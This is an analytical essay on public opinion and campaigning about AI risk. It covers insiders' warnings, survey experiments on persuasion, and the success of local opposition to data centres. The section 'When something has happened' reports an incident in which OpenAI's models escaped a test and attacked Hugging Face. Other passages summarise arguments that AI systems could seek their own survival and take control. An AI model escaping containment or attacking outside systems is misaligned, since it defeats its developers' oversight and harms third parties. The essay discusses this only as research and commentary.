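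What signatories stand to gain or lose by warning about AI could explain why people listen to them. In an invented example, an onlooker thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. A chief executive who benefits from sounding the alarm would do so 80% of the time if the danger were real and 40% of the time if it were not. That warning is twice as likely if the danger is real, so it doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. An employee with a lot to lose would speak out 30% of the time if the danger were real and 3% of the time if it were not. That warning is ten times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the original odds to 10 to 4, or 71%.

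An employee is less likely than a chief executive to warn that the technology is dangerous, but the employee's warning is more convincing because there are fewer other reasons to give it. To be convincing, an insider needs both knowledge of the technology and something to lose. A cleaner at the same company who resigned in fear might lose just as much, but if the cleaner knew nothing about the technology, the resignation would be equally likely whether or not the danger was real, so it shouldn't change an onlooker's mind.

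By this standard, *Pacing the Frontier* was a weaker signal than its number of signers suggests. The signers knew the technology, and included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several of Anthropic's founders. But signing was fairly safe for most of them, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also signed and OpenAI said it agreed with the idea. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names from the public list. They may have expected trouble, but onlookers can infer little commitment from an anonymous signature.

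The 15 employees who signed the superintelligence statement had less protection, because none of their leaders had signed it and its demand would have stopped what their companies were trying to build. A letter about military AI also challenged employers more directly. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that nearly 1,000 people urged their own companies to resist American military pressure to loosen restrictions.

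People can also believe an insider and still be angry. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. The writer Cal Newport quoted this in an article titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. To a reader who reacts this way, someone who believes that and keeps working at Anthropic is admitting to wrongdoing, a problem Coxon avoided by leaving.

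### When company heads ask to slow down

During 2026 the heads of the leading companies began using language closer to the campaigners' own. In June Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI systems capable of building their successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. Many news outlets reported that the company wanted a global pause, but ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* pointed out that Anthropic had written only that having the option to slow down or pause would be good. ControlAI called this language deliberately vague.

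After the July breach, Sam Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, in the days after Coxon resigned, chief executives of frontier companies called for a slowdown, and public attention to AI risk surged (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, 2026). In November, Amodei set out what AI legislation should contain and described steps Anthropic had taken alone, including delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks (Mowshowitz, *AI #197*).

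Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) said the warnings could increase the companies' political influence and attract investors before the companies sold shares. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of extinction drew attention away from existing dangers, such as AI in weapons. President Trump called the talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China.

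In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that suited it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". Albergotti also cited Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincerely worried but thought this made things worse, since they were building AI anyway. Sincerity is therefore only a partial defence. A six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity than an essay because it costs money, though not much for such a company.

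*The MisAnthropic Statement* campaigned on the complaint that Anthropic was warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its signers included the founders of PauseAI, the head of ControlAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Hendrycks as saying that the signers "disagree on almost everything".

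The text's accusation that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation" helps explain how they could all sign. The Center for AI Safety complains that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, while someone who shares Sacks's view could read the accusation as a complaint that Anthropic wants too many rules. The coalition's breadth makes the charge hard to dismiss as one faction's grudge, but it also means that the signers have no common policy to offer a reader they persuade.

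The statement did not visibly deter investors. In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, urged people to think twice before buying the shares. The next day Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, the most any company had ever raised by going public, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Investors had only a day to react, and people about to buy shares in an AI company are a poor guide to public opinion.

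For campaigners, support from company heads is probably most useful as evidence that the danger is real. Extinction is harder to dismiss as a fantasy of outsiders when the people selling the product mention it too. Bernie Sanders used the warnings this way after Coxon resigned, saying that "the very people building this technology admit" the threat, and then promised a bill to pause AI development. Sanders did not need anyone to trust the companies, but when company heads propose their own remedies, listeners have to trust their motives as well as their knowledge, so suspicion does more damage.

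## What technical arguments do to public opinion

The extinction statement of 2023 named a danger but did not explain how it might come about. Campaigners who want people to believe in that danger have to add something, and they use the word "argument" for three quite different things:

- Reasoning about how AI could go wrong, for example that nobody knows how to give a very capable system the goals its makers intend.
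- Authority, such as the fact that the heads of AI companies say their technology could kill everyone.
- Incidents, such as an AI system breaking out of a test.

A speaker may use reasoning, authority and a real incident within a minute. Reasoning works only on listeners who follow several steps, and authority works only on those who trust the speaker. An incident works if listeners take a small failure as a sign of larger ones to come. In experiments, reasoning has changed most people's views only slightly, and citing well-known people has not worked reliably. Describing a real incident may work better, but the evidence for that comes from a few focus groups.

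### Reasoning about the danger

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* collects the main arguments that AI could destroy humanity. It was published by AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop. One argument is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals by themselves, but won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. According to this argument, the systems will be highly competent and so will gain the power to achieve their goals. AI will therefore control most of the future, and people will fare badly.

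Reasoning of this kind is easy to weaken because a sceptic only has to cast doubt on one premise. Suppose a listener thinks each of the three premises is 80% likely if the ones before it are true. The conclusion is then 51% likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If a sceptic persuades the listener that AI's goals may well turn out to be harmless, and the listener lowers the second premise to 40%, the conclusion drops to 26%.

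AI Impacts tested its arguments on about 570 Americans in four polls, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out humanity or take away most of its power, read one argument, and then gave a new estimate. In the first poll, which showed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. Those who lowered their estimates often said they had found the argument fairly compelling.

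The main poll, of 500 people, left out the counterarguments. This time 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. Some of the movement was probably noise. People who answered with a slider moved much more in both directions than people who typed a number, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same point on a slider twice.

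A dummy argument casts more doubt on the results. AI Impacts presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the 11, although it came third from last at raising estimates. AI Impacts calls the polls "small and scrappy", and only about 45 people read each argument, so the exact ranking is unreliable. With that caveat, arguments about people losing control of ordinary human processes, such as developing technology too fast, did better than arguments about AI as a new and hostile kind of agent.

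The first poll may be more realistic, because opponents raise counterarguments in public debate. But the poll didn't include any replies to them. A reader of the results suggested printing a reply under each counterargument, which is roughly what happens when an advocate takes questions in front of an audience.

One such event took place at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then spent about 35 minutes questioning Soares and raising objections, and the audience asked more questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 people's survey answers from before and after the event.

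The median estimate of the risk, assuming that nobody outside the companies intervenes, went from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. That looks like a jump of 20 points, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Newcomers to the subject moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change |
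|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

A good talk is unlikely to produce a rise of 12 points or more among the general public, even though most of them would fall in the top row or above it, because Soares's audience was not typical of the public. These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93% of them agreed with the extinction statement before Soares spoke. Only one had heard nothing about the subject. Their median estimate at the start was about 50%, compared with 11% in AI Impacts' polls.

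Half of the roughly 180 people in the room are missing from the comparison, including 40 who answered only the first survey. Some may have left because the talk annoyed them. Those who stayed may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who is one of the study's two authors, even though the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. The survey suggests that an advocate who can reply to objections may avoid the reversal that AI Impacts saw, but a friendly audience could explain the difference equally well.

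### Fear, hope and the remedy

Sociologists who study movements call a way of presenting an issue a frame. According to David Snow and Robert Benford, who developed the idea, a frame must include a diagnosis (what is wrong and who is to blame), a prognosis (what should be done) and a reason for people to act. AI Impacts' arguments are nearly all diagnosis, so someone could accept one completely and still see no point in a pause.

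An experiment on 1,200 Americans shows why the remedy matters. Johanna describes the experiment, done for a master's dissertation at Oxford, in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk). A control group read no article. Three other groups each read a different article explaining that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One article emphasized the danger, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

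The frightening article raised readers' sense of the risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest rating on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. People who felt hopeful tended to support a pause less, perhaps because people who think experts have the problem under control see less need to stop.

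The results for regulation were different. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article also found it more credible and were more inclined to think that regulation would work. Fear may therefore work better for a group that wants a pause than for one that wants safety standards, because the second group also has to convince people that the standards would be effective.

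Johanna advises caution about the results, having tested many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each tone, so something else about the articles might explain the differences. But unlike the Harvard survey, the study had a control group, so it is better evidence that reading about the danger can change opinions, at least for a few minutes.

Narratives may have a similar effect. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia became more concerned about AI after reading any one of several stories about its risks. The study compared answers before and after reading, so some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

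### Jobs and children before extinction

A campaign can also switch to a different topic. In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, and those about existential risk did worst.

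The foundation used best-worst scoring, which market researchers call MaxDiff. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so they saw 60 messages, counting repeats. Each message therefore came up about 3.3 times per person, or about 3,500 times in the whole survey.

The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. If a message appeared 3,500 times and people picked it as best 1,200 times and worst 500 times, it would score (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,500, or +0.2. A negative score means people picked the message as worst more often than best.

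This method makes people choose, so it is good at separating messages that a person might otherwise rate four out of five across the board. But it measures only relative appeal. Each question produces one best and one worst, so the scores average zero and some message has to come last, even if all 18 would persuade people. Suppose a message about jobs would get six people in 100 to sign a petition, and a message about extinction would get five. Almost everyone might pick the jobs message over the extinction message, and the scores would then be far apart, even though using the jobs message would gain the campaign only one more signature per 100 people.

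The test also had no group that saw no messages, so it can't show whether any message made people more willing to act. Each theme had only three messages, so a single message could noticeably change its average. One about an AI therapist who made a user doubt "what's even real anymore" pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. Extinction's low score is less likely to be due to one badly worded message, since the theme ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups. The exception was people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six.

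*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological reasons for the low score: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and engage less with things they have never experienced. Each is plausible, but the paper acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that they affect opinions about AI. The three reasons also don't explain why, in Johanna's experiment, frightening people about extinction increased support for a pause. Both results can be right, because a message can have some effect and still appeal less than one about someone's job.

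Critics of the 2023 letters feared that talk of extinction would distract people from immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this by showing news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe did not make respondents less concerned about immediate harms. Respondents were also much more concerned about these harms than about existential ones, which fits the foundation's ranking. The critics were apparently wrong about the public, though talk of extinction could still distract newspapers and parliaments.

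People who worry about one concern with AI also tend to worry about others. When Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 such concerns, a statistical analysis found that one dominant factor, how worried they were overall, explained much of the variation in their answers. A message about jobs may therefore appeal to many of the same people as a message about extinction.

### More concern but no more signatures

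Losing work to AI is the theme with the widest appeal, but the largest experiment on the subject suggests that it is not the best one for getting people to act. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of automation and AI, and others read nothing. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.

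Participants then said whether they thought politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three real petitions on Change.org. The table shows how each group differed from the people who read no statement.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No clear change |

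The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who thought something should be done, which started at 64%, but did not make people more willing to sign. Support for breaking up or regulating big technology companies was no higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. A possible reason, based on the Seismic Foundation's own focus groups, is that people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

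Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did, so stated intentions were a poor guide to action. Participants could reach the petition only through a link at the end of the survey, which must have reduced the number of signatures, but real campaigns lose people in the same way.

About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups, though a sample of that size might have missed a small lasting effect. Participants had also been through a lot of other news in between, including Donald Trump's election win and the collapse of the German government. A campaign can't count on a quieter news period, so it would have to repeat its message.

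The same survey suggests why many people find technical reasoning hard to follow. Respondents chose among three explanations of how chatbots such as ChatGPT work: by prediction, by a fixed set of rules, or by a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain. Only 24% of those who read no statement chose prediction, the correct answer, which is less than the third expected from random guessing. It is difficult to explain how an AI system might acquire unwanted goals to people who think programmers wrote its rules one by one.

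### Whose word people take

In AI Impacts' polls, the argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates of the chance of disaster, even though people who can't follow the technical reasoning might accept the conclusion on an expert's authority. A commenter suggested that the argument may have reassured participants. They were told that experts gave human extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", but half of them had put the chance of disaster at 11% or more.

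*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. This could hurt a campaign if people discount AI scientists' warnings, but it could also help, because people already have concerns similar to those in the warnings.

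Only one of these experiments varied the messenger while keeping the message almost the same. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of their 2,142 American participants a text saying that AI harms the environment, for example by using as much electricity as whole countries. Others read that AI could save energy in buildings, and a control group read neither text. Half of the texts attributed the information to a scientist and half to a news article.

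The source of the text made almost no difference. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text made people's view of AI's environmental impact 28 points worse when it came from a scientist and 30 points worse when it came from the news. How much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge was the only measured outcome that clearly depended on the source. With so many outcomes, one such result could easily be due to chance.

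The negative texts shifted beliefs about AI's impact by 29 points, but shifted support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only about 5 points on a scale of the same length. Campaigners may therefore completely change how someone sees the problem without gaining much support for the remedy.

The scientist in that experiment was unnamed and had nothing obvious to gain, unlike the heads of AI companies. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. They heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal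 dial tests* (2026).

Conservatives have since heard more reasons to doubt such warnings. In September Vice President JD Vance called company heads' pleas for regulation a "Trojan horse", and David Sacks spoke of an "orchestrated media campaign" to alarm the public. *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* (2026), an L.A. Times opinion column, reports both claims and rejects them. These remarks came weeks after the focus groups, so they can't explain the reaction in July. They may make it more common, because listeners who already distrust a technology billionaire have now heard a politician they like give reasons for that distrust.

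### When something has happened

Engagious rewrote its script for a second round in August. It removed the three company heads and described the July incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that many people had called the incident a "warning shot".

The change had what Engagious calls a "sizable persuasive effect". In July, participants had dismissed talk of future catastrophe as fearmongering and science fiction. In August, after hearing about the incident, they found such talk plausible, and many were horrified. Several mentioned films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*, and the incident's resemblance to science fiction seems to have helped persuade them.

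However, the incident supports only part of the reasoning. It is evidence that an AI system can act against its makers' wishes and get past the barriers around it. It is much weaker evidence that such a system could take power from humanity, and its immediate consequences were limited. The focus groups may not have drawn this distinction. In July, they seem to have had no sense that the first steps were possible.

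The result should be treated cautiously because Engagious does not say how many people took part, and focus groups are small and not random samples. Other things besides the incident also changed between the rounds. The August script included an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced a weak complaint that AI makes people "dumber" with a more popular one that it is dehumanising. Participants may have found the later parts more believable because they liked the earlier parts better. A proper test would use one script and randomly assign participants to hear about the company heads, the incident or neither.

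Most of the August participants had not heard of the attack before, although newspapers had covered it for weeks. That may explain why it had no visible effect on Quinnipiac's polls. To persuade people with the incident, a campaign would still need volunteers or money for advertisements to tell them about it.

Search data also suggest that particular events attract more interest than warnings. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* compared worldwide Google searches over four years. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a very low level when the extinction statement came out. The British government's AI safety summit in November 2023 hardly affected them. In August 2025, news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot, produced a much larger surge in searches about AI and suicide. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, also rose. People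 search for many reasons, so this is evidence of attention rather than support.

For some policies, a campaign may not need to prove that a catastrophe is plausible. In July, Engagious found that participants supported all six of the policies it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The six included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch", but not a pause. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules. If people will accept safety rules because they are concerned about jobs, children and privacy, arguments that catastrophe is plausible matter mainly to campaigners who want to stop AI development.

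### Persuading the few who persuade others

Experiments on ordinary people may miss the effect of technical arguments. An argument that turns one reader in a thousand into an organiser and leaves the rest unmoved would barely change a poll, but that organiser might found a local group, brief politicians or persuade a newspaper to cover the subject. On this view, reasoning about AI produces campaigners, experts and journalists, who then influence everyone else by means other than technical argument.

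The history of the AI campaigns is consistent with this. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which advises against talking to the public about extinction, says in a footnote that people in the AI safety community were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". It describes them as unusually able to face such a message. That may be true, but movements often begin with unusual people. ControlAI's meetings with British lawmakers also suggest that a few employees with a good case can win over influential people one at a time.

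Older research supports the next step, in which a few people influence many others. Studies of American elections in the 1940s found that conversations with local opinion leaders influenced voters more than the mass media did. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports a similar argument by Neri and Cozman that experts' public statements can make people aware of existential risk from AI even without actual incidents. In Johanna's experiment, people who read the frightening or the hopeful article were slightly more likely to say they would start a conversation about AI's risks.

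An organiser who joined a campaign because of a technical argument may use a different argument to persuade others. For example, an organiser who fears that AI will cause extinction might talk to neighbours about their children's use of chatbots, and the neighbours might then support stricter rules without hearing the technical argument. A survey would record the neighbours' concern for children but not the argument that led the organiser to campaign.

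The claim that arguments recruit experts is weak. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Each read one of four texts, such as an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why advanced AI might be dangerous, or a magazine article that did not mention the subject. Their opinions hardly changed, whichever text they read. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

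Field also found that about 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival. Experts who knew such concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% thought we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest.

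Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. If so, explaining the research to more experts should persuade some of them. But the cause could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Much of the small group of safety researchers in the sample came from a single safety fellowship, which they had presumably joined out of interest in the subject.

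Testing the indirect route would take a different kind of experiment. If an argument turns one reader in 1,000 into an organiser, a study with 500 readers has about a 61% chance of producing none. It would be more efficient to start with people who are already curious. An organisation that runs a popular course on AI risk could allocate places by lottery, then a year later compare how many winners and losers had joined a campaign, written to a politician or taken a job in the field.

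A second experiment could test whether recruits change public opinion. Researchers could offer a briefing on AI risk to journalists at randomly chosen local newspapers, then poll people in those towns and in towns whose newspapers got no offer. If opinion moved only where newspapers got the offer, technical arguments would account for some public support, even among people who could not repeat them. If opinion moved in neither group, the arguments might still explain why some people run campaigns against frontier AI, but not why so many others agree with the campaigners.

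## Why opposition to data centres wins votes

Opponents of data centres have the best record of any campaigners against AI's expansion. They talk mainly about electricity, water and land, and say little about how AI works. Their success is a useful test of the three explanations for public support because the other side is much richer and the campaigners rarely need anyone to believe a theory about future machines.

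### What the campaigns have won

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on 3 November 2026, 21 of them in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects, according to a CNBC count cited in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Across all the contests, 77% of voters opposed the industry, according to Mother Jones.

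Many of these measures limited or paused data centres rather than banning them, despite some of the headlines. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that the most common type capped electrical demand, usually at 25 megawatts, and that some pauses lasted only 180 days. A 25-megawatt cap keeps out the huge sites that AI companies want but allows an ordinary data centre. But The New Republic counted at least six places that voted to ban construction. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

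Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 votes partly because of where the votes took place. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and residents are most likely to start one where they expect to win. Earlier results varied more. In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted to require public approval for large tax-funded development districts, which data centres can use (Route Fifty, *Data centers hit the ballot this year*, 2026). Monterey Park, California, passed a permanent ban on data centres by 10,321 votes to 1,362 (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*).

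New York went further than any town on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the first statewide moratorium, a one-year halt on new centres of at least 50 megawatts (Coen, 2026, *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). The order exempts applications that were already complete and centres that mainly serve research, education or medicine. A month earlier, the legislature had passed a stricter bill that would have covered centres of 20 megawatts or more, according to Mondaq's *New York's Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

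Campaigners have also won without a vote or an order. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. The tracker's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* puts the total for all of 2025 at $152 billion in one part and $156 billion in another. From April to June 2026, the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

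These sums overstate the campaigns' power, because a delayed project may still go ahead. Delays made up $46 billion of the $64 billion in the tracker's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. The two counts probably differ because protests and lawsuits also lead developers to abandon or postpone projects where no ban exists.

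### How quickly opinion turned

*In this U.S. hot spot for data centers*, by Halper, Clement and colleagues, reports that the share of Virginia voters who said they would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in March 2026. The figures come from a Washington Post–Schar School poll, which is better evidence than an opt-in web survey because it drew a random sample from the voter register and reached most people by phone. Virginia has hundreds of data centres, but opinion also turned in parts of the state far from the main cluster, so many voters must have changed their minds because of something they read or heard.

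National polls show the same change. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% opposed a data centre in their area in March 2026, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area in response to a similarly worded question in the same survey. The news outlet Heatmap has asked voters the same question four times. Opposition rose from 42% in August 2025 to 51% in February 2026, then to 71%, and then to 75% in August 2026, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) and Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* (2026).

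The level of opposition that polls find depends on the answers they offer, as it does in general polls about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts opposition to data centres at 61% in June and July. Another 25% chose "neither", an answer that Heatmap and Gallup seem not to have offered. Annenberg's figure for opposition had still risen by 12 points in four months.

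So far this seems to be an American phenomenon. In its slides *The opposition to data centers* (2026), the London research firm Public First describes it as currently "uniquely American". Other rich countries also have data centres and worries about AI, so neither is enough to explain what happened in the United States.

### Costs close to home

Half of the opponents in a follow-up Gallup survey mentioned the resources data centres use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic or loss of land, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, such as higher bills. Mike Greenfield, whose firm conducts Heatmap's polls, told Pluribus News that the growing opposition was "mostly about energy costs".

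In a Harvard survey of 1,000 Americans, people's expectations about the quality of life in their community were nearly three times as closely linked to their support for data centres as any other factor measured (Salata Institute, *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, 2026). The link between support and expected electricity prices halved once the analysis accounted for pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life.

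Greenfield and the Harvard survey can both be right. The survey compared people at one time, in November 2025, whereas Greenfield was explaining a change over several months. If everyone's electricity bill rises together, bills may turn the whole country against data centres without explaining why one neighbour is more hostile than another. "Quality of life" is also so general that asking about it may be little more than asking whether someone wants the building there.

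Voters care about these effects even when they misjudge them. Data centre revenue has helped Loudoun County, Virginia, lower its property tax rate by 30% over the past decade. Yet in the Post–Schar School poll, only 25% of the county's voters said data centres had a positive effect on the rate, and Halper and colleagues report that 51% thought the centres were making their tax bills worse. Claims about water are often exaggerated too, but almost two-thirds of speakers at the Howell Township meeting made them, according to Understanding AI. Being easy to picture seems to help an argument more than being accurate. A resident can immediately picture a dry well or a larger bill, while loss of control over AI takes several steps to explain.

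In Virginia, 56% of voters said data centres were good for jobs, but they were still uncomfortable with a new one. This suggests that the industry would gain little by repeating an argument that many people already accept.

### A decision that residents can win

Scholars of movements use the term "political opportunity" for features of the political setting that make a campaign more likely to succeed, such as allies in office or a forthcoming vote. Campaigners bring their own resources, appearances and arguments, but opportunity depends on who has the power to decide, when they will decide and what happens if they do nothing.

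In Howell, the developer needed an exemption from the zoning rules. The planning commission had to hold a public meeting, so opponents knew where and when to go. More than 100 people spoke, and the meeting lasted until after 2 a.m. If the officials refused the exemption, the land would stay as it was. Campaigners for a pause have to get governments or companies to do something new, which is harder.

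People who need one refusal will usually do better than people who need everyone's consent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer needs four approvals, for zoning, power, water and a tax break, and residents have a 25% chance of stopping each one. If the four decisions are independent, the developer has a 0.75⁴, or about 32%, chance of getting them all, so the residents have a 68% chance of winning. Now suppose a pause needs the agreement of four governments, and campaigners have the same 25% chance with each. Their chance of winning is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. In practice, one government's agreement would make the next more likely, so the real gap is smaller.

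Several Ohio towns adopted a 25-megawatt limit on data centres, but a statewide proposal to ban those at or above the same limit did not qualify for the 2026 ballot. Public opinion was probably not the obstacle, because 57% of Ohio adults supported legal restrictions and caps on demand in an October 2026 poll, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). A statewide petition needs far more signatures than one in a small town, where a few hundred can be enough.

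Campaigners also try other routes when they lose. After Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed a state moratorium, communities around the country turned to ballot measures instead, according to MultiState. Only 23 states let citizens put their own measures to a vote.

Some local governments now restrict data centres before a developer proposes one in their area. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium until 2031 without a specific proposal to stop, citing its water supply. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a centre in a neighbouring city across the state line, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). A town can keep data centres out with a moratorium without anyone else's agreement, as some European countries did when they banned GM crops.

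### Neighbours, national groups and politicians

The side with less money won, but it had plenty of the other resources that McCarthy and Zald describe. In Festus, Missouri, where residents are fighting a $6 billion project, local groups drove neighbours to the polls and spoke to voters at polling places, according to the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*. In Joliet, Illinois, Black and Latino residents had fought pollution from warehouses and lorries for years before nearly 80% of the city's voters chose to restrict data centres. People in such places can already contact each other, while a new group that fears superintelligence has to find its members one by one.

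National organisations, including Food and Water Watch, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the Democratic Socialists of America, have also supplied resources to local campaigns, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams (2026). This help makes it harder to credit the results to volunteers alone, though it was far less than the industry spent.

The campaigns also look strong by the standards of Tilly and of Wouters and Walgrave. Halper and colleagues interviewed opponents with different politics, including a 78-year-old who called herself a "bleeding-heart" liberal and a 64-year-old government worker who identifies as a Christian conservative. It is also easier to turn out a large share of residents in a small place. Even 200 people at the Howell meeting would have been one in 40 of the township's residents, while a London march would need more than 200,000 people to match that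 proportion.

This fits the experiments in which diverse and well-behaved crowds won more support, but it does not confirm them. No published experiment appears to have varied who turns up to oppose a data centre, and *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) describes research on public opinion on the subject as limited. Most Americans who now oppose a local data centre have probably never attended a hearing, so the crowd's appearance could have influenced them only through the news.

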